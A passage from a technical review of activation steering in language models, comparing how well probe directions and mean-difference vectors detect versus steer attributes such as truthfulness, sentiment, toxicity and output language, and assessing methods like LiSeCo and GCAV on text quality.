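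Detection worked best near $\lambda=\tau$ in every model, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. In the table, the steering columns compare the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ with the mean difference, which counts as 100 percent:

| Attribute | Model | Best detection (AUROC) | Steering at $\tau$, main test (%) | Steering at $\tau$, matched texts (%) |
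|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21 | 29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25 | 19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64 | 130 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76 | 22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79 | 34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100 | 54 |

In the main test, the best detector of truthfulness had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. The best detector of sentiment steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99 to 111 percent of its effect. In Llama and Qwen, the best sentiment detector was at $3\tau$, so its figures are higher than those in the table. Directions between the mean difference and the best detector steered sentiment 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the mean difference did.

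The sentiment result depends heavily on the texts used. In the main test, the detector read up to 120 words of a review, but steering acted on the 24-word opening with the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the short text for both, the direction at $\tau$ steered only 22 to 54 percent as strongly as the mean difference. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. In Llama, the best detector had moved to $32\tau$, so its direction probably steered more strongly than the 22 percent measured at $\tau$, but Sadeghi and Becker do not report a figure.

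Gemma's 130 percent for truthfulness also comes from the matched test, where removing an instruction from the steering prompt reduced the mean difference's effect by about two thirds. The direction at $\tau$ looks strong mainly because the mean difference it is compared with had become weak. In all six matched cases, however, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were.

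### Why the best detector steered truthfulness weakly

A simple calculation accounts for much of the gap. If the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along $\Delta\mu$, the effect of $w_\lambda$ relative to the mean difference should be

$$\frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\cos(w_\lambda,\Delta\mu),$$

where $a_\lambda$ and $a_{\Delta\mu}$ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the permitted side effect. Near the discriminant, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. A cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as hard would give 38 percent.

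The formula predicted the shape of the steering curve well, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 between predicted and measured effects across the family of directions. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, it underestimated the effects of the intermediate directions, so the output in those cases must also have responded to something outside $\Delta\mu$.

Gemma's mean difference barely detected either attribute, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Yet it steered truthfulness almost as strongly as Qwen's did, so a direction doesn't have to detect an attribute accurately to steer it. Much of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along very noisy coordinates that are uninformative about the attribute and don't affect the output, so they make detection much less accurate but interfere little with steering.

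Across ten depths, three models and two attributes, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. In later layers, truthfulness remained detectable but became almost impossible to steer. Between layers 14 and 28 of Llama, the best AUROC fell only from 0.960 to 0.937, while the mean difference's effect on the answer gap fell from 0.33 to 0.01, even though the permitted side effect was larger at layer 28. Sentiment remained steerable at that layer. A likely explanation is that the model has already used the information about truth by that depth, though the experiment did not test this.

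Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another, which shows how steering vectors and detectors differ. They fitted a linear map $M$ from the hidden states of model A to those of model B on neutral text, and another map $N$ in the opposite direction. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, so it becomes $M\delta$ in model B. A detector with weights $w$ scores a state, so one first maps B's state back to A and scores it there, which gives the detector weights $N^{\top}w$ in B. Gemma's mean difference steered Llama and Qwen 62 to 81 percent as strongly as their own mean differences when it was mapped as a displacement, but had almost no effect when it was mapped as a detector. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' point that a classifier's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object.

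All these results are for the last token's hidden state. Sadeghi and Becker tested averaged states for detection only, so the size of the gap for a mean-pooled classifier is unknown. Averaging reduces variation between tokens more than variation between texts, which could move the discriminant either closer to the mean difference or further from it. The discriminant would not change if averaging shrank the variance equally in every direction.

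They also computed their detectors from a formula rather than training them. When there are fewer training texts than coordinates and little regularization, logistic regression ends up near the direction that separates the two groups of texts by the widest margin. That direction can differ from every member of the family. PPLM also never adds $w$ to a hidden state, so a poor result for adding a detector's weights is stronger evidence against the later practice than against PPLM.

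### Earlier comparisons

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, and Marks and Tegmark both found that the mean difference can steer a model towards truth better than the weights of a trained probe. These studies compared only the two fixed directions, at strengths the researchers chose, so they could not show whether a direction between the two works better, or whether the more effective one did better only because it disturbed the model more.

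The largest comparison, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested several ways of detecting and producing 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The researchers trained each method on 144 examples per concept. To test steering, they added the concept's vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

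| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One vector trained for both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Two directions can have the same AUROC and still be different. In the two-coordinate example, the directions at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=\tau$ both have AUROCs above 0.99, but a unit push along one moves the first coordinate by 0.01, while a unit push along the other moves it by 0.32.

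The vector trained for both tasks shows that a single direction can both detect and steer well. Its detection score was within 0.004 of the best, and its steering score was more than five times the probe's. It steered better because Wu and colleagues trained it partly to make the model more likely to write the desired answers when they added the vector, whereas an ordinary probe's training doesn't use that information. But such training doesn't guarantee success, since a vector that they trained only on the model's output scored just 0.026.

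The comparison may be slightly unfair to the probe. Wu and colleagues set the strength of each push to a chosen factor times the largest score that the direction gave any text. Hidden states vary little along a discriminant-like direction, so the same factor produces a shorter push along it. Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 factors for each concept, which may have made up for this. They also trained the probe on individual tokens, not on averages over a text.

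The mean difference did not steer the model strongly either. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored nearly four times as high.

Part of the mean difference's success comes from the subtraction. A language model's hidden states cluster around a large common offset rather than around zero. If $f$ is the attribute's direction and $b$ is the offset, the average hidden state of texts with the attribute is roughly $f+b$. With $f=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,10)$, a step of length 1 along that average moves the first coordinate by only about 0.10. Subtracting the average of other texts removes $b$, so the same size step moves the first coordinate by 1.

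Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, tested this by subtracting the average hidden state of general text. At one layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the subtraction raised the accuracy of task vectors from 29.2 to 45.7 percent across six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all pointed towards the same words before the subtraction, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous". Afterwards, the fantasy vector pointed towards "enchanted" and "magical".

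The results of Jorgensen and colleagues show why one should subtract a second average, although doing so did not help at every layer. They did not compare their vectors with a probe, so the results do not show that these vectors steer better than a classifier's weights. The practical benefit is that the second average can come from general text, so one does not have to define what counts as text without the attribute, which is hard for something like a fantasy story.

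### Readable attributes that resisted steering

Choosing the mean difference doesn't help if the model's output doesn't depend on the attribute. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the finding that gamblers and investors tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett computed a mean difference from 756 pairs of prompts that described a gain or loss as open or as settled. At layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, it separated new open prompts from new settled ones, including some written by a different language model.

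They then added the vector while the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, and pushing towards "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero every time. A vector that controlled the bets should have raised them in one direction and lowered them in the other. The test was somewhat noisy, since about a quarter of the prompts had no usable pair of answers to compare.

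The model probably did not base its bets on whether the gain or loss was settled. Within matched pairs of prompts, the change in the hidden state along the vector correlated at only 0.07 with the change in the bet. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled. This time, steering shifted the answers in the intended direction, but only slightly. Pushing toward "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14 to 20 percent, and pushing away lowered it to 12 percent. The vector therefore seems to have had some connection with the concept but hardly any with risk-taking, and a better way of computing it would not have changed that.

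*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a linear probe could predict answer correctness in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Using averaged hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer to a logic puzzle would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Part of the probe's success may come from detecting hard questions, but in 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, it scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time.

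Steering along directions from such probes did not improve the answers, perhaps because correctness depends on many steps and is not a quality that a vector can add. If the model has overlooked a premise, its hidden states may contain signs of the error, but removing those signs does not supply the premise. Kirin's failed attempts do not rule out that another method would work, because they cover one small family of models and used directions from earlier probes, not the one with the AUROC of 0.758.

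### When separation does predict steering

Other studies seem to show the opposite, that attributes which are easier to read are also easier to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed mean differences for 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety in six models. They measured how steadily adding the vector raised the model's preference for the desired answer to multiple-choice questions. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

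$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariances of the two classes and the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all coordinates. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or for the layer.

This is compatible with the results of Sadeghi and Becker, because the ratio does not measure how well the best detector works. In the example with $\Delta\mu=(1,1)$ and variances of 1 and 0.01, the ratio is $2/2.02=0.99$. If the second variance fell to 0.0001, the discriminant would separate the classes ten times as widely relative to the spread of its scores, but the ratio would rise only to 1.00. The ratio is high only if the mean difference is large compared with the total variation in the hidden states, but a detector can be accurate using a single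 coordinate where the class means differ and the variance is small.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial hidden states in which they knew the attribute's true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. The ratio may therefore predict steering because noisy data give a poor estimate of the vector. They note that they did not test cause and effect or measure open-ended writing or fluency.

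Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar relationship on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. The hidden states of the two classes separated cleanly along the mean difference where steering worked well, and overlapped where it worked badly. The differences within individual pairs of examples, which are averaged to give the mean difference, explain part of this. In the datasets that were easy to steer, they pointed in similar directions. In the hardest ones, some were almost at right angles to their average, so the mean difference represented few of the examples it came from. Steering moved the model away from the desired answer on about a third of test questions across all datasets, and on 3 to 50 percent in individual datasets.

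In one dataset that was hard to steer, the two classes did not overlap at all along the discriminant. This is weak evidence that an attribute can be perfectly readable but barely steerable, because Braun fitted the discriminant to 1,000 hidden states with 4,096 coordinates each and then projected the same states onto it. With so many coordinates, a linear classifier could have separated the states even if their labels were random. The overlap along the mean difference is more informative, since that direction is not fitted to separate the training examples.

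Both sets of findings can therefore be true. Steering with the mean difference tends to work better for attributes whose classes it separates clearly, but for any one attribute, the direction that separates the classes best is usually not the one that steers best.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Changing an attribute can mean adding or removing it, and a direction that works for one may not work for the other. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for a direction that determines whether a model writes in English, Chinese or Spanish. For each layer, Srivastav found the main directions of variation among hidden states and kept the one that best separated two languages, without training a classifier.

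Qwen3.5 2B answered English prompts entirely in English until Srivastav added the language direction at layer 17, scaled to three times the usual gap between the languages. It then wrote fluent text in which 95 percent of the characters were Chinese. In another test, the language direction produced 99 percent Chinese, while a random vector of the same length produced only 3 percent, so the effect did not come from just disturbing the model.

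To remove the direction $d$, Srivastav subtracted each hidden state's component along it,

$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over texts in both languages. With Chinese prompts, doing this in the early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at 89 percent. Only at the last layer did it fall sharply, to 18 percent. For Spanish, too, the language often survived.

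Srivastav concludes that the model's encoding of language is partly redundant, using more than one direction. Suppose the model writes Chinese whenever either of two coordinates is high. Raising one is then enough to switch the language to Chinese, but if both are high, lowering only one doesn't stop the model from writing Chinese. A detector trained on either coordinate would be accurate in both situations.

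The two interventions also differ in size. Because $\mu$ lies halfway between the languages, removal moves an average Chinese text only half the gap towards English. Srivastav pushed Chinese text by twice the gap at layer 18, four times as far, and the share of Chinese fell to 0.3 percent. Some of the apparent redundancy may therefore reflect the smaller shift that removal makes.

### Which attributes read and steer alike

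Output language and how readily a model answers "I don't know" are among the best candidates for steering. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and separated the questions that a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from those it never answered correctly. Adding the mean difference towards "unknown" replaced many wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again with "I don't know". The share of "I don't know" answers to these questions rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept repeating its wrong answer. The best detector steered 73 to 100 percent as strongly as the mean difference, a much smaller gap than for truthfulness.

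In both cases the label largely describes what the model is about to write. The model already said that it didn't know on 68 to 92 percent of the questions labelled "unknown". Truthfulness, by contrast, depends on how an answer relates to the facts, and correctness depends on how a whole line of reasoning turns out. In the betting study, the label described the prompt, but the goal was to change a decision that the model may have made on other grounds. A detector seems to steer better the more closely its attribute is tied to the model's next words.

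Sentiment only partly fits this pattern. Steering sentiment worked well in the main test and at nearly every depth, but much of the detector's strength at $\tau$ disappeared when both tests used the same texts. The steering effect was on the words right after "Overall, the experience was", not on whole passages.

The evidence for this pattern comes from a handful of attributes, most of them tested in a single study each, and from models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the pattern is a reasonable guess about where steering will succeed. There is stronger evidence that the best detector may not be the best steering vector, since it was not for two attributes in three models at almost every layer. The mean difference is the better default for adding a fixed vector, but only testing the model's output can show whether it works for a given attribute.

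## When a satisfied classifier does not mean a satisfactory text

A test of steered text has to distinguish between the classifier's score, the attribute as a reader would judge it, and the quality of the text. Quality covers everything else the reader wants, including fluency, relevance and correct facts. The fifth premise, that a high score means the text has the attribute, does not imply that the text's quality is good.

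Steered text can be about the target concept and still be useless. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter model towards the concept "carrot", and it wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over.

### What a harder push does

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured how attribute and quality change as the push grows. They steered 13 models with mean differences, most of them computed from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. One vector was meant to make summaries easier to read. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 1, and the averages over 250 samples were:

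| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Adding half the mean difference (strength 0.5) produced the whole gain in simplicity. At strength 2, most of that gain had disappeared and fluency had more than halved. At strength 5, the summaries were less simple than without steering. But each increase in strength moves the hidden state further along the mean difference, so a detector that measured position in that direction would rate the summaries at strength 5 as the simplest.

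As steering strength increased, the summaries first included invented details that suited the target attribute, then repeated words associated with it. One news article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its statements about flying over Ukraine. A 1-billion-parameter model steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5 wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". This summary is readable and has the target attribute, but it turns the criticism into praise. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that ruined the summaries of smaller ones.

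Over-optimization means pushing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what its user cares about. A linear score is prone to this because it has no upper limit. Suppose texts with the attribute score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A push that raises the score to 20 puts the hidden state 18 standard deviations above that average, where the classifier had no training texts. The classifier still rates this state as more likely to have the attribute than any real text, because a linear formula indefinitely extends the trend between texts without the attribute and texts with it.

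Ranking finished samples by their score is less risky than pushing on the hidden state. Suppose the score is the sum of the attribute and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same spread. If a text scores 4 points above average, then on average 2 of those points come from the attribute and 2 from the error. Picking the highest-scoring of ten samples therefore still improves the attribute, by about half as much as it raises the score. Pushing on the hidden state can move it to values that don't occur in ordinary text. The push makes the smallest change that raises the score, and that change may mostly raise the error.

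### Why the steering classifier cannot be the judge

Once a program has pushed every hidden state to a high score, the score can no longer reveal a failure. Suppose a toxicity classifier detects 95 of 100 abusive texts and misses five politely worded ones. If the program steers until the classifier accepts every text, any remaining abuse is of the kind the classifier misses. Its 95 percent detection rate on unsteered abusive texts does not show how much abuse remains.

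A second classifier is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same labels may share biases, such as treating a dialect as abuse. It is more direct to have the texts judged by people, or by an automatic judge that people have tested. Macocco and colleagues compared a large language model's ratings with their own on 1,200 texts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.78 for the presence of a concept and 0.62 for fluency. For the removal of toxicity, it was 0.86 on 200 texts.

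### LiSeCo and the smallest sufficient change

One response to over-optimization is to push no further than necessary. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024; reviewed version 2026) replaces the fixed push with an allowed range for the score. A separate linear probe at each layer is trained to predict the attribute from the hidden state of a text's last token, without averaging. During generation, each probe scores the state of the latest token, from which the model predicts the next one. If the score is within the range, LiSeCo leaves the state alone. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the state that brings the score to the edge of the range.

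To derive this change for a single upper bound $c$, let $W$ be the probe's weight vector and $x$ the hidden state, so that the score is $W\cdot x$. Any change $\theta$ has a part along $W$ and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds length without altering the score, so the smallest change has none of it and must be $\theta=tW$ for some number $t$. The new score has to equal the bound:

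$$W\cdot(x+tW)=W\cdot x+t\lVert W\rVert^2=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{c-W\cdot x}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\,W.$$

With $W=(3,4)$, $x=(2,1)$ and $c=5$, the score is $6+4=10$ and $\lVert W\rVert^2=25$. This gives $t=-5/25=-0.2$ and a change of $(-0.6,-0.8)$, which has length 1. The new state is $(1.4,0.2)$, with a score of $4.2+0.8=5$. A state of $(1,0)$ scores 3, so it stays as it is. Adding $(-0.6,-0.8)$ to every state would needlessly lower that score to −2, and would lower a score of 20 only to 15, still far outside the range.

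Users set the range in probabilities, which the program converts into scores. For example, a probability of at most 0.005 means a score of at most $\ln(0.005/0.995)=-5.3$. Users can also set a lower bound, which lets them ask for an intermediate value. The method needs no gradient during generation and adds very little time.

However, the change always follows the probe's weights, and a good detecting direction may be a poor steering direction.

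### What LiSeCo guarantees

LiSeCo guarantees that, at every layer where it intervenes, the probe's output for the changed hidden state is within the allowed range, apart from rounding errors. This follows from the algebra alone, so it would hold even for a probe trained on random labels. The change is the smallest possible for each layer separately, but not necessarily for the whole network, because a change in one layer affects all later ones. Cheng and Amo Alonso start from the whole-network problem and simplify it because it has no closed-form solution.

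Their Appendix C gives a condition under which the guarantee would extend to the text. Let $f(x)$ be the probe's output for a state $x$, and let $a(x)$ be the attribute score of the text that the remaining layers produce from it. The condition is

$$f(x)=a(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathbb{R}^d,$$

including all the states that no real text produces. Keeping $f$ in the range would then keep $a$ in it too. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice.

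The condition is very implausible for a linear probe. The probe's output depends only on $W\cdot x$, so if the condition held, moving the state any distance perpendicular to $W$ could never change the attribute of the generated text. The condition also concerns text the model is about to write, whereas the probe's training labels describe text the model has already read. It treats the generated text as a function of a single state, although the later layers also use the cached keys and values of earlier tokens. Even if the condition held, a reader might disagree with the result, because $a$ is an automatic scorer.

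### How the steered texts turned out

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, changing all layers from about the eighth onwards. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90 percent accurate for toxicity, just over 80 percent for sentiment and almost 100 percent for telling English from Spanish. For toxicity and sentiment, the models continued harmless ten-word openings, half of which the unsteered model had previously continued with toxic or negative text.

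The alternatives were prompting an instruction-tuned version of each model, adding the difference between two prompts' hidden states (Turner and colleagues' ActAdd), and Linear AcT, which rescales and shifts hidden states to resemble those of texts with the target attribute. With an allowed range of 0 to 0.005, LiSeCo reduced negative text at least about as well as Linear AcT and better than the other methods. It was also competitive at reducing toxicity, and its perplexity stayed close to the unsteered model's. Part of the improvement over the unsteered model may be chance, since a fresh unsteered sample could also have been harmless, but this would not favour one steering method over another.

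Lowering the allowed probability steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative texts, but even extreme settings did not eliminate them. The hidden states met the target at every steered layer, so the remaining toxic and negative texts are direct evidence against the fifth premise. The toxicity probes were more accurate than the sentiment probes but did not give more control, since toxicity changed over a narrower range than sentiment.

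The text classifier that rated the output in these two tests had also labelled the probes' training data, so it was not an independent judge. It reads the text and not the hidden states, so it can detect when steering has failed. But the probe can learn the classifier's mistakes, which the classifier will then count as successes. For toxicity, there is some evidence that the classifier is reliable. Macocco and colleagues used the same one, and across combinations of model and method, its average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.96 with those of their human-checked judge. However, none of their methods had learned from this classifier's labels, so the result does not show how reliable it is when the steering method has.

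The Spanish test avoids the problem, since the labels came from the dataset and a separate classifier judged the output. LiSeCo outperformed the alternatives here. The table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, followed by perplexity, for different choices of layers:

| Layers changed | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer only | 0.78 / 9.0 | 0.46 / 11.1 | 0.57 / 8.6 |
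| From layer 8 on | 0.99 / 11.0 | 0.92 / 10.6 | 0.99 / 11.8 |
| All layers | 0.99 / 21.5 | 0.96 / 10.4 | 0.98 / 41.8 |

Satisfying one almost perfect probe in the middle of the model did not reliably produce Spanish. Changing the first layers as well had little effect on the output language but roughly doubled Llama's perplexity and more than tripled Mistral's, so text with the same attribute can vary widely in quality.

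The position of Gemma's hidden states could also be a poor guide to its text. Given an opening from a European Parliament debate, Gemma wrote more than 20 English words before switching to Spanish, although LiSeCo kept the probes' probability of English at or below 0.005 throughout. On such openings, its average probability of Spanish was only 0.61, and on computer code 0.29, while Llama and Mistral stayed at about 0.89 or higher. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probes had learned only to separate English from Spanish, so they may have treated anything that wasn't English as Spanish.

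### GCAV and a strength for each prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, arrive at almost the same formula. Their method, GCAV, gives a model about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for an insulting and a polite comment. It then trains a logistic regression on the hidden states at each layer. The steering vector is $v=w/\lVert w\rVert$. If the probability is outside the limit, the strength is

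$$\epsilon=\frac{c-b-w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

and otherwise it is zero. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by $v$ gives LiSeCo's change, with the classifier's constant $b$ included. GCAV calculates a strength for each prompt and applies it at selected layers. For several attributes at once, a numerical solver finds the smallest total strength that satisfies all the classifiers.

GCAV-Input labels the training states by the kind of prompt, while GCAV-Output keeps only prompts whose responses actually had or lacked the attribute. Both were tested on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Toxicity was measured on 1,000 highly toxic prompts, and the sentiment task was to continue 1,000 negative film reviews positively. Classifiers that were not used in the steering scored the outputs on both tasks.

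| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.181 | 13.7 | – | – |
| Prompting | 0.191 | 60.0 | 0.528 | 2.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.163 | 6.8 | 0.484 | 10.4 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 34.1 | 0.424 | 24.9 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 8.2 | 0.501 | 16.7 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 21.3 | 0.557 | 5.1 |

GCAV-Output halved toxicity, while a prompt asking for harmless text slightly increased it. On sentiment, GCAV-Output beat prompting by only three points. The comparison with ActAdd changes both the vector and the rule for setting its strength, so it can't show how much the adjustable strength contributed. That strength correlated only weakly with the prompt's toxicity (0.23 for GCAV-Input and 0.15 for GCAV-Output).

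Arithmetic, a method that combines several sets of token probabilities, had the lowest toxicity on the base version of the model, scoring 0.214 compared with 0.349 for the better version of GCAV. But many of its replies were fragments such as "What?" and "Me too", which are harmless because they have almost no content. Zhang and colleagues excluded Arithmetic from the toxicity comparison because its perplexity was 174. It also did slightly better than GCAV-Output on sentiment, 0.496 against 0.483, but its perplexity was eleven times as high.

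Samples in the GCAV paper show milder damage to the text. When Zhang and colleagues steered a model towards sports and asked it how to make a bomb, its refusal included a warning against making "any other dangerous sports equipment".

### Testing attribute and quality together

The claims that LiSeCo and GCAV preserve quality rest mainly on perplexity, which is weak evidence. Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between average perplexity and judged fluency across 48 combinations of model and method. Repetition can lower perplexity, as it did with PPLM, and original writing can raise it. The share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency much better, with a correlation of 0.81. Cheng and Amo Alonso's sampling settings penalised repetition, which may have made perplexity less misleading in their tests but may also have hidden some of the damage from steering.

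Separate averages for the attribute and for quality also don't show how many texts have both. If 60 percent of texts have the attribute and 60 percent are of good quality, the share with both could be anything from 20 to 60 percent. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, therefore count a text as a success only if it passes three tests. They had models finish short stories in a different language from the opening. A classifier had to recognise the target language, and the ending had to be closer in meaning to a plausible reference ending than to an implausible one. The text also had to be about as predictable as normal text in that language, according to a simple model based on short word sequences. They avoided a neural model for this last test because it might assign high probability to repetitive text, as the steered model does.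 The test of meaning is lenient, since an unrelated ending would pass it about half the time.

LiSeCo did better than the mean difference on five of eight models and worse on two, with no clear difference on the other. For most models, the best setting limited the probability of the wrong side of the boundary to $10^{-8}$, equivalent to a score 18.4 points past the boundary. If the probe's probabilities were accurate for steered states, a limit of 0.1 would already have given the right language nine times out of ten. LiSeCo could steer every model into English but had trouble steering EuroLLM and Gemma 3 from English into other languages. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a probe can separate two languages accurately without finding the regions that determine which language the model writes.

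### Steering, prompting or both

Whether prompting works better than steering depends on the model and the task. Braun and colleagues rated the sentiment of news summaries from −1 to 1. With Llama 3.2 1B, the average was −0.08 for a neutral prompt and 0.27 for a prompt asking for a positive summary. Steering gave an average of 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Steering could make the summaries more positive than prompting did, but only at strengths that reduced their quality. Prompting barely affected quality, and in larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering.

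Combining prompting with steering allowed weaker steering. In Gemma 3 12B, a suitable prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction. Without the prompt, the same shift took a strength of about 1.5. Braun and colleagues also tried to avoid unnecessary changes, as LiSeCo does, by not steering when the state was already further along the vector than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control.

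Macocco and colleagues found a sharper division between adding and removing an attribute. They tested 60 concepts and toxicity on four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than three steering methods at adding a concept and produced more fluent text, but all three steering methods were better at removing toxicity.

Steering added hardly any concepts in the instruction-tuned models. That seems to conflict with the results of Braun and colleagues, who changed sentiment and readability in safety-trained models. The difference may come from the kind of attribute, because a model can make a summary more positive and still follow its instructions, but it has to change the subject of a story about something else to include a carrot. The methods also differed, since Braun and colleagues added their vectors directly to the residual stream and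 Macocco and colleagues did not.
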